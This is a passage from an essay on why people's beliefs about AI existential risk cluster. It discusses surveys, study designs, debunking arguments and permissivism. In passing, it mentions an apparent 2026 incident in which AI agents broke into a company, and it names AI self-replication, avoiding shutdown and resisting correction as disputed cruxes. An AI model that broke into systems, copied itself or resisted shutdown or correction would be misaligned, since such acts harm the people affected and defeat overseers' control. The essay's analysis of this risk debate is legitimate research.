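Asking the same people more than once removes some of these problems. In the one-factor model, if the disposition and its loading stay the same, subtracting a person's earlier answer from their later one cancels the disposition's effect. A stable disposition can therefore explain why people's answers go together, but not why those answers change together.

Sudden news can show whether a change in one belief leads to a change in another, provided the news bears on only one of them. The release of GPT-4 during the 2023 forecasting project was a poor test, because governments were also starting to react. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face has the same problem, because it bore on both how AI agents behave and how carefully companies handle them.

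In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, machine learning researchers as a group gave a date by which machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task. In the 2023 survey, that date was about 13 years earlier. Yet the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5% in both years. If researchers commonly inferred danger from short timelines, that estimate should have risen.

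This is only modest evidence against inference. The question about extinction had no deadline, so some researchers may have thought the date didn't affect whether catastrophe would eventually happen. Many people choose round numbers such as 5%, which can hide small changes in a median. The two surveys also sampled different groups of researchers, so the stable median doesn't show that individuals kept the same estimate.

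The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in 2025, is better suited to this question because it surveys experts and superforecasters repeatedly. But researchers would have to compare each person's changes, because averages don't show whether the same people changed both their timelines and their estimates of risk. Suppose timelines shorten by five years on average while average P(doom), meaning the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, rises by two percentage points. Everyone might have made both changes, as inference would predict. The averages would be the same, though, if half the panel only shortened their timelines, by ten years, and the other half only raised their P(doom), by four points. The comparison should preferably cover at least three surveys, so that researchers could see whether timelines changed before or after estimates of risk.

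The 2026 incidents could also show whether sceptics who asked for demonstrations of danger change their minds when they see them. No published survey appears to have asked the 22 participants in the 2023 project the same questions again. Even if one did, the Hugging Face attack would not settle their main crux, autonomous replication, because agents can break into a company without being able to copy themselves or avoid being shut down.

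A researcher would also need to measure small probabilities precisely. If evaluators found those abilities, the median sceptic's estimated probability of existential catastrophe would rise tenfold, but by less than one percentage point. A survey that offered "under 5%" as its lowest answer would not detect that change.

### A study that could separate the explanations

A better study could combine several of these methods. Researchers would recruit about 800 people with similar knowledge of AI, including concerned and sceptical machine learning researchers and forecasters. A month before asking them anything about AI, they would measure each candidate disposition with questions on other subjects. Participants would judge long arguments in economics and biology, some alarming and some reassuring. They would also choose between Ellsberg's urns, give their views on vaccines and nuclear power,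 rate their trust in institutions and take a personality test.

The researchers would then ask for conditional forecasts, which show what each person's reasoning implies. For example, a woman might give a 60% chance that AI will far exceed human abilities by 2040. She might put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at 20% if it does and 5% if it does not. Her P(doom) should be 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 5%, or 14%. If new evidence raised the 60% to 80%, her P(doom) should rise to 17%. Someone who gave the same chance of extinction whether or not AI far exceeds human abilities by 2040 should not change their P(doom).

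Next, a randomly chosen half of the participants would read evidence about timelines, such as the fact that AI systems reached gold-medal scores at the Mathematical Olympiad ten years before superforecasters expected. The text would not mention danger. The other half would read an unrelated text of the same length. Everyone would give new forecasts immediately and again a month later, in case they needed time to work out the implications.

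The follow-up should include a crux that depends little on timing, such as whether an AI of a given ability would find it difficult to kill every person. If the evidence about timelines had merely made AI feel frightening, respondents might give a more worried answer to this question too. If they were only drawing inferences from timelines, they would answer it much as before.

If P(doom) estimates had a standard deviation of 25 points, researchers would need about 1,100 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an average rise of three points. Adjusting for participants' starting estimates would reduce this to about 400 if the starting and later estimates correlated at 0.8. Researchers could also choose which belief to change based on how many others it seems to influence. *Belief Network Analysis* (Vaisey and Boutyline, 2017) discusses political belief systems in which some beliefs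 are central and others peripheral. *Tailored interventions into broad attitude networks towards the COVID-19 pandemic* describes interventions aimed at attitudes with more or fewer connections.

Finally, participants would answer matched questions about another debate that has a similar structure but little connection to AI, such as whether sending powerful radio messages to other stars is dangerous. The case for danger also depends on several steps without a track record: someone would have to receive the message, be far more advanced than humans, wish humans harm or not care about them, and be able to reach them. People could disagree about each step, and few would know their political party's position.

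| Result | Shared disposition | Inference | Package learned from a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence about timelines changes P(doom) | No | Yes, by about as much as people's conditional forecasts imply | Only if their group changes its view |
| Dispositions measured outside AI predict several cruxes | Yes | No | Only if the group attracts people with that disposition |
| The same people worry about messages to other stars | Yes, if the disposition is a general one | No | Only if their group has a view on the subject |

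Real beliefs probably have several causes, and the study could estimate how much each contributes. Suppose that, before the experiment, worry about timelines has a correlation of 0.4 with P(doom). If raising that worry by one standard deviation raises P(doom) by 0.1 standard deviations, inference from timelines to risk accounts for about a quarter of the correlation. The remaining 0.3 must come from inference in the other direction or from common causes, such as shared reading or a disposition. Comparing people who gave the same answers about arguments, urns, technology and institutions would show how much of that 0.3 is explained by the dispositions measured by those answers.

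## When does a shared disposition bind beliefs legitimately?

If researchers ran that study and found one disposition behind a person's answers to several cruxes, they would know why the answers go together but not whether any of them is wrong. The disposition binds these beliefs legitimately if it bears on whether they are true, and spuriously if it does not.

### Policies, information and mere influences

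Some dispositions are general policies for weighing evidence. For example, trust in abstract argument is not about AI, but it affects how much each abstract argument about AI persuades a person. The policy is a good one if abstract arguments are right about as often as the person assumes.

Other dispositions carry information about the question. An engineer who has watched aviation regulators ground unsafe aircraft has learned something about how institutions respond to danger, and her trust in them is based on what she saw. A colleague whose parents taught him to respect authority might get the same score on a trust questionnaire without any such evidence.

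Group identity and mood do not bind beliefs legitimately. For example, a person might give a higher P(doom) after a bad night's sleep than after a good one without having learned anything about AI in between.

The accusation "you only believe that because you trust regulators" is therefore ambiguous. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, points out that the cause of a belief can also be a reason for it. In his example, he believes Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen, and the memory both sustains the belief and is evidence for it. The aviation engineer could defend her trust in the same way.

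*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) defines an irrelevant influence as something that has affected a person's belief but does not bear on its truth. The definition applies to one person and one belief at a time. If Elise was born in San Francisco, her birthplace is irrelevant to whether her views on gay rights are correct, but not to someone else's belief about where she was born. Similarly, the same disposition can be a good reason for one belief and an irrelevant influence on another. Justified trust in institutions, for example, bears on how well society will respond to AI, but not on whether an AI could kill people in remote places.

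### The debunking argument

A debunking argument tries to weaken a belief by explaining where it came from. For AI risk, it would run as follows:

1. A disposition explains why a person holds a belief about AI risk.
2. The disposition does not track the truth of that belief, meaning that it would have led the person to the belief whether or not it was true.
3. The person should therefore be less confident in the belief.

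Vavova's main example is the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later realised that Oxford graduates of his generation tended to accept a distinction between statements true by meaning alone, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and statements true because of how the world is. Harvard graduates, who knew the same arguments, tended to reject it. Cohen had gone to Oxford because Europe sounded more exciting, which is no reason to think the distinction is sound. A safety researcher who nearly took a job building products at an AI company might similarly worry that their P(doom) depends on which job they took.

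The claim that a disposition explains a belief is often too strong. Most of the traits in the surveys described earlier account for only a few percent of the variation in attitudes to AI, and even a high correlation across people would not show what sustains one person's belief. A student may start reading about AI safety because she is anxious, then be convinced by an experiment. If she would drop the belief on learning that the experiment was flawed, her anxiety explains only how she came across the evidence. If anxiety did raise her estimate of the risk, say from 8% to 10%, she should correct only for that increase and return to 8%.

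The claim that the disposition does not track the truth can also be challenged. People trust members of their own party more, and this may be loyalty. *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information* (2024) suggests instead that people who want true beliefs infer that their own side is more likely to be right. They may be mistaken, but they are responding to what they take to be evidence of reliability.

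A fearful temperament may also be useful in some circumstances. Joshi's *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?* discusses "negativity bias", the tendency to weigh bad things more heavily than good ones. This bias helps people notice real threats in a dangerous world but leads them to take needless precautions in a safe one. Whether it makes beliefs about AI more accurate therefore depends on how dangerous AI is, which is the question in dispute.

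The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin rejected the step from these premises to lower confidence. He held that good reasons for a belief remain good whatever led a person to accept them, and that the person can regard a helpful upbringing as luck. Vavova replies with a thought experiment. Participants watch a video, read data on whether pet therapy relieves suffering, and find the data compelling. The experimenters then reveal that half the videos contained hidden images that led viewers to interpret the data in a particular way, but not who saw which video. A participant cannot reasonably answer that the data were compelling and that they must have been lucky enough to see a video without the images, because the data might have seemed compelling either way.

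Suppose the therapy had a 50% chance of working before the data came in. Half the participants see the hidden images, which convince all of them that it works. Among the rest, the data convince 80% if the therapy works and 20% if it does not. A convinced participant who knew nothing about the images would put the chance that the therapy works at 80%. But counting those who saw the images, 90% of all participants would be convinced if it worked and 60% if it did not, so the chance is 90 ÷ (90 + 60), or 60%. The participant should still think the therapy probably works, but with much less confidence.

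Irrelevant influences are so common that doubting every belief they affect would leave people with few beliefs. Vavova's rule is that people should revise a belief only to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken, meaning a reason that does not rely on the belief or the arguments for it. The participants have such a reason, because each has at least an even chance of having seen the images, but the experimenter, who faces only a bare possibility of hidden influence, does not. Vavova rejects a stricter rule that people should lower their confidence unless they can independently show that they are reliable, because it would lead to general scepticism.

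By her rule, a sceptic who learns only that cheerful people tend to be sceptical has little reason to change his mind. He would also need evidence that cheerfulness had affected his own answer and tends to make such answers less accurate. Yarandi (2023) describes "gray cases", in which learning about an irrelevant influence justifies worry but not giving up the belief. That worry is a reason to investigate further.

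According to Vavova, White thinks such worries get their force from disagreement, so Cohen should worry because intelligent people at Harvard reject his view. She answers that a dictator could brainwash everyone into the same belief, and the lack of dissent would not make that belief reliable. If only cheerful people became AI researchers, their agreement that AI was safe would be similarly poor evidence.

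### Both sides can use the same argument

If differences in anxiety explain why some people worry about AI, they also explain why others do not. A critic who dismisses people who worry as anxious should expect the reply that sceptics are complacent, and the debunking argument gives no reason to prefer either charge.

Explanations based on incentives are just as easy to reverse. In an online discussion of the 2022 forecasting tournament, one person suggested that safety researchers gain money and status by exaggerating the danger, and another replied that AI developers gain them by playing it down. Someone also argued that people who expect catastrophe are more likely to become safety researchers, which would make experts' estimates too high. But forecasters who expect catastrophe may also leave forecasting to work on safety, which would make those who remain unusually unworried about the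 risk. All these explanations could be true at once, and we still wouldn't know which group's estimates were more accurate.

But the same doubt can affect high and low estimates very differently. Suppose a sceptic with a P(doom) of 0.1% and a concerned person with one of 25% each learn there is a 10% chance that their temperament has misled them and the other person's figure is right. The sceptic's estimate should rise to 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 25%, or about 2.6%, and the concerned person's should fall to about 22.5%. Both move by about 2.5 percentage points, but the sceptic's estimate is now about 26 times as high, while the concerned person's has fallen by only a tenth.

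The sceptic could answer that the original 0.1% already allowed for such mistakes. But a 0.4% chance that the concerned person's figure of 25% is right would contribute 0.1% by itself, so this answer is consistent only if the sceptic gave that figure less than a 0.4% chance of being right. Such confidence in one's own judgement needs good evidence, though this does not show that the concerned person is right.

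The argument favours one side only if there is independent evidence about which disposition leads to more accurate beliefs. Cohen could have stayed confident if he had known that Harvard's professors were so charismatic that their students adopted their views uncritically, while Oxford's were too dull to have this effect. Likewise, if anxiety caused concern about AI, evidence that anxious people overestimate many unrelated dangers would count against that concern. Evidence that calm people underestimate such dangers would count against scepticism.

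### Can one side be wrong about everything?

Beliefs that go together without any logical connection seem especially likely to come from an irrelevant influence. Joshi discusses a survey in which 406 online workers gave their views on nine American political issues, such as abortion, carbon taxes and the minimum wage. An answer on one issue does not commit a person to an answer on another, but a single left-right dimension accounted for 44.2% of the variation in the answers.

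A partisan who thinks her side is right about all nine issues must think the other side is wrong about all nine. Ignorance is a poor explanation for such consistent error, because people who guess on a two-option physics test get about half the answers right. Joshi argues that partisans should moderate their views unless they can explain why their opponents would be wrong so consistently.

A shared disposition could explain why one side is wrong about several questions at once. Joshi gives the example of an engineer whose figure for the moon's gravity is wrong and who therefore makes a series of mistakes in planning a landing. Similarly, people concerned about AI risk could be wrong about timelines, dangerous goals and society's response because they trust abstract arguments too much, and sceptics could be wrong about all three because they trust such arguments too little. These questions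 are also more closely related than abortion and carbon taxes, since short timelines give people a reason to expect trouble with control. Correlated answers are therefore weaker evidence of bias in the AI debate than in party politics.

Hedden, in *The Rational Partisan*, replies to Joshi that belonging to a cluster of opinion can even be a good sign. His model includes many independent thinkers who do better than chance on a set of unrelated questions. If each has a 60% chance of answering any question correctly, then with three questions, 22% will get all of them right (0.6 cubed), 14% will miss only the first, and likewise for the second and the third, and 6% will get all of them wrong. The fully correct combination is the most common, so a cluster forms around the truth. Other clusters form when people copy an opinion leader.

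An independent thinker who is 60% confident in her answer to each of ten questions has a 0.6% chance of being right about all of them. If there are two clusters and she finds herself at the centre of one, that chance rises to about 50%. But her confidence on each question that divides the clusters should fall from 60% to about 50%, unless she has evidence about which cluster is right. She may find this evidence in the arguments, or by looking honestly at whether she reached her views alone or copied someone.

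Hedden's result is hard to apply to AI catastrophe because nobody knows whether independent thinkers do better than chance on such questions. If each thinker had a 40% chance of being right on each question, the most common combination of answers would be all wrong. The model also assumes that an independent thinker's mistakes on different questions are unrelated, which would be false if a disposition affected every answer.

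### Could opposite dispositions be equally rational?

The philosopher William James wrote in 1896 that people should seek truth and avoid error, and that these are separate aims. They can conflict, because someone who believes nothing avoids error but never learns the truth. A person who mainly fears missing a truth will accept a claim sooner than one who mainly fears error.

Pettigrew's *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality* develops this idea for probabilities. According to Babic's (2025) review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the theory has three parts: a way of scoring probabilities, the probabilities themselves, and a decision rule for choosing between them. Pettigrew treats attitudes to risk as part of the decision rule.

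A common scoring method penalizes each probability by the square of its difference from the outcome, which is 1 if a catastrophe happens and 0 if it doesn't.

| P(doom) | Penalty if no catastrophe happens | Penalty if catastrophe happens |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.01 |

A person with no evidence who wanted to avoid the worst penalty for error would choose 50%. Someone more willing to risk a large error for the chance of being nearly right could choose 10% or 90%. Caution about error therefore differs from caution about catastrophe, since it counts against confident predictions of doom as much as confident predictions of safety.

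A person's priors are the probabilities they assign before seeing the evidence. Pettigrew argues that rationality permits many attitudes to epistemic risk, and that these lead to different priors, which usually lead to different conclusions from the same evidence. He concludes that permissivism is true. *Epistemic risk and permissive rationality (part I)* (2020) defines permissivism as the view that some bodies of evidence allow several rational responses. Its opponents accept the uniqueness thesis, that any body of evidence allows only one.

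Schwarz raises worries about this account in *Pettigrew on epistemic risk and the demands of rationality*. In a follow-up, *An alternative model of permissivism about epistemic risk*, he argues that rational priors must favour some possibilities over others. Without unusual evidence, for example, people should expect observed patterns to continue and witnesses to tell the truth. He suggests that rationality may still permit a range of priors. This restriction on priors would not settle the dispute about AI, because the two sides expect different patterns to continue. A sceptic may point to the many technologies that humanity has survived, and a concerned person to the steady growth in what AI systems can do.

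Permissivism would have to allow very different priors to make the typical estimates on both sides rational. A concerned person's P(doom) of 25% means odds of 1 to 3, while a sceptic's 0.1% means odds of 1 to 999. If the two had the same evidence and agreed on its strength, their prior odds must have differed by a factor of 333. New evidence that was 1,000 times as likely with a coming catastrophe as without one would raise the concerned person's estimate to 99.7% but the sceptic's only to about 50%.

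Vavova points out that evidence of an irrelevant influence can still be troubling under permissivism, because it may show that someone has broken their own standards. A sceptic applies two standards if they reject theoretical arguments for danger for lacking a track record, but accept an untested theory that AIs will respect human property rights. A concerned person does the same if they accept a long argument for catastrophe but dismiss an equally long argument for safety as speculation.

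If permissivism is true, both sides in some disagreements about AI risk may be rational. Each side could then stop looking for the other's mistake in reasoning and look for evidence strong enough to outweigh their different priors. A government would still have to choose one policy, and two estimates can both be rational without being equally accurate.

### The cost of relying on one judgement

Even a legitimate disposition makes a person's answers less independent. Suppose someone has an 80% chance of being right about each of three cruxes. The table compares a person who judges each crux separately with one whose answers all depend on a single judgement about how much to trust abstract arguments.

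| Result | Three separate judgements | One shared judgement |
|---|---|---|
| All three answers right | 51% | 80% |
| Some right and some wrong | 48% | 0% |
| All three answers wrong | 0.8% | 20% |

Both people get 2.4 answers right on average. The shared judgement makes getting every answer right more likely, but it also makes getting every answer wrong 25 times as likely. This matters when people treat each crux as a check on the others. One mistake about how to weigh arguments would be enough to make a sceptic wrong about timelines, control and society's response, so the fact that catastrophe requires all three mistakes is less reassuring than it might seem.

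A person may also count the same reason several times. Suppose they start with a 10% probability that AI is seriously dangerous and hear three arguments, each of which would triple the odds on its own. Three independent arguments would raise the probability to 75%. But if all three are persuasive only because of the same assumption about how minds work, together they may justify little more than a single tripling, which gives 25%.

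A poll of people with similar temperaments is also weaker evidence than its size suggests. For example, if 20 equally accurate forecasters share a disposition that makes their errors correlate at 0.5, their average is only about as accurate as that of two independent forecasters (20 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.5) = 1.9).

A partial remedy is to set the disposition aside and see which answers change. A person concerned about AI risk could ask what they would believe about control if they relied only on experiments with existing systems. Some dispositions are too basic to set aside. Vavova imagines a version of Cohen whose beliefs all rest on the distinction he learned at Oxford, so that without it he would have nothing to reason from. Trust in argument may be almost as basic, since people need arguments to decide which arguments to trust. But they can set aside their trust in arguments about AI and ask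 how reliable similar arguments have been in other fields.

### One test for the six candidates

Researchers could test all six dispositions proposed as common causes by checking whether each one improves a person's accuracy on questions whose answers become known. They would measure each disposition, collect forecasts on a wide range of subjects and score them with the squared penalty. The questions would need to include both alarming and reassuring outcomes, because a pessimist would score well after a bad decade even if pessimism didn't improve accuracy in general. Good scores would still be only indirect evidence about AI catastrophe, which may differ from all the subjects tested.

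Trust in abstract argument may or may not be a reliable guide to the truth. In the 1930s, the physicist Leo Szilard argued that a nuclear chain reaction was possible, and physicists produced one in 1942. The biologist Paul Ehrlich argued in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, but they did not. Hand-picked examples can support either trusting or distrusting such arguments, so a fair test would need every prediction of a certain kind from a certain period. A commenter in *ingroup deference*, a discussion among effective altruists, defends a related trait, arguing that effective altruists were by temperament more open to possibilities from science fiction and that more of these came true in the past decade. But the commenter does not count the possibilities that never came true, and openness to strange events is as compatible with expecting a wonderful future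 as a catastrophic one. The tie in short-range accuracy between experts and superforecasters does not show whether these dispositions are reliable either.

Technology optimism would probably improve forecasts about some ordinary products, such as whether a newly approved vaccine will prove safe. An optimist who has noticed how often engineers find and fix faults has a better reason to be confident about medical software than about an AI that resists correction.

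Risk aversion, in the strict sense, cannot pass the test because it affects choices rather than forecasts. If it changes the stated probability, it will slightly reduce accuracy. A forecaster who believes 10% but says 15% raises the expected penalty from 0.0900 to 0.0925. Researchers would need more than 1,000 separate questions to have a good chance of detecting a difference that small. Caution could therefore distort people's forecasts without noticeably damaging their records.

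Trust in institutions is the disposition most likely to pass a test that uses questions bearing directly on a crux. Researchers could ask people to predict whether companies will publish the safety tests they have promised, or whether legislatures will meet their own deadlines. A person who trusts reliable institutions and distrusts unreliable ones should predict these outcomes well, while someone who trusts all institutions equally should not, even if both have the same average level of trust.

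Personality traits may improve accuracy without justifying a particular view of AI. A conscientious forecaster may do better by checking more sources, but this should move her answers towards the evidence, whether that makes her more or less concerned. Anxiety, by contrast, raises estimates of danger, so it would improve accuracy only where most people underestimate danger. Researchers would therefore have to score anxious people's forecasts separately for pandemics, crime, financial crises and other risks. If anxious people did better on all of them, people concerned about AI could reasonably treat their anxiety as a useful guide.

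Political outlook has the weakest claim to bind beliefs legitimately. An outlook that made people more worried about AI than their opponents in 2023 and less worried in 2026 is unlikely to be a good guide to how dangerous it is. Party members might defend trusting their own side on the grounds that it has usually been right, but each party would need a record of forecasts to show this. Neither side seems to reason better than the other about politics in general. Joshi cites research by Gampa and colleagues in which liberals and conservatives were equally prone to judge an argument's logic by whether it supported what they already believed.
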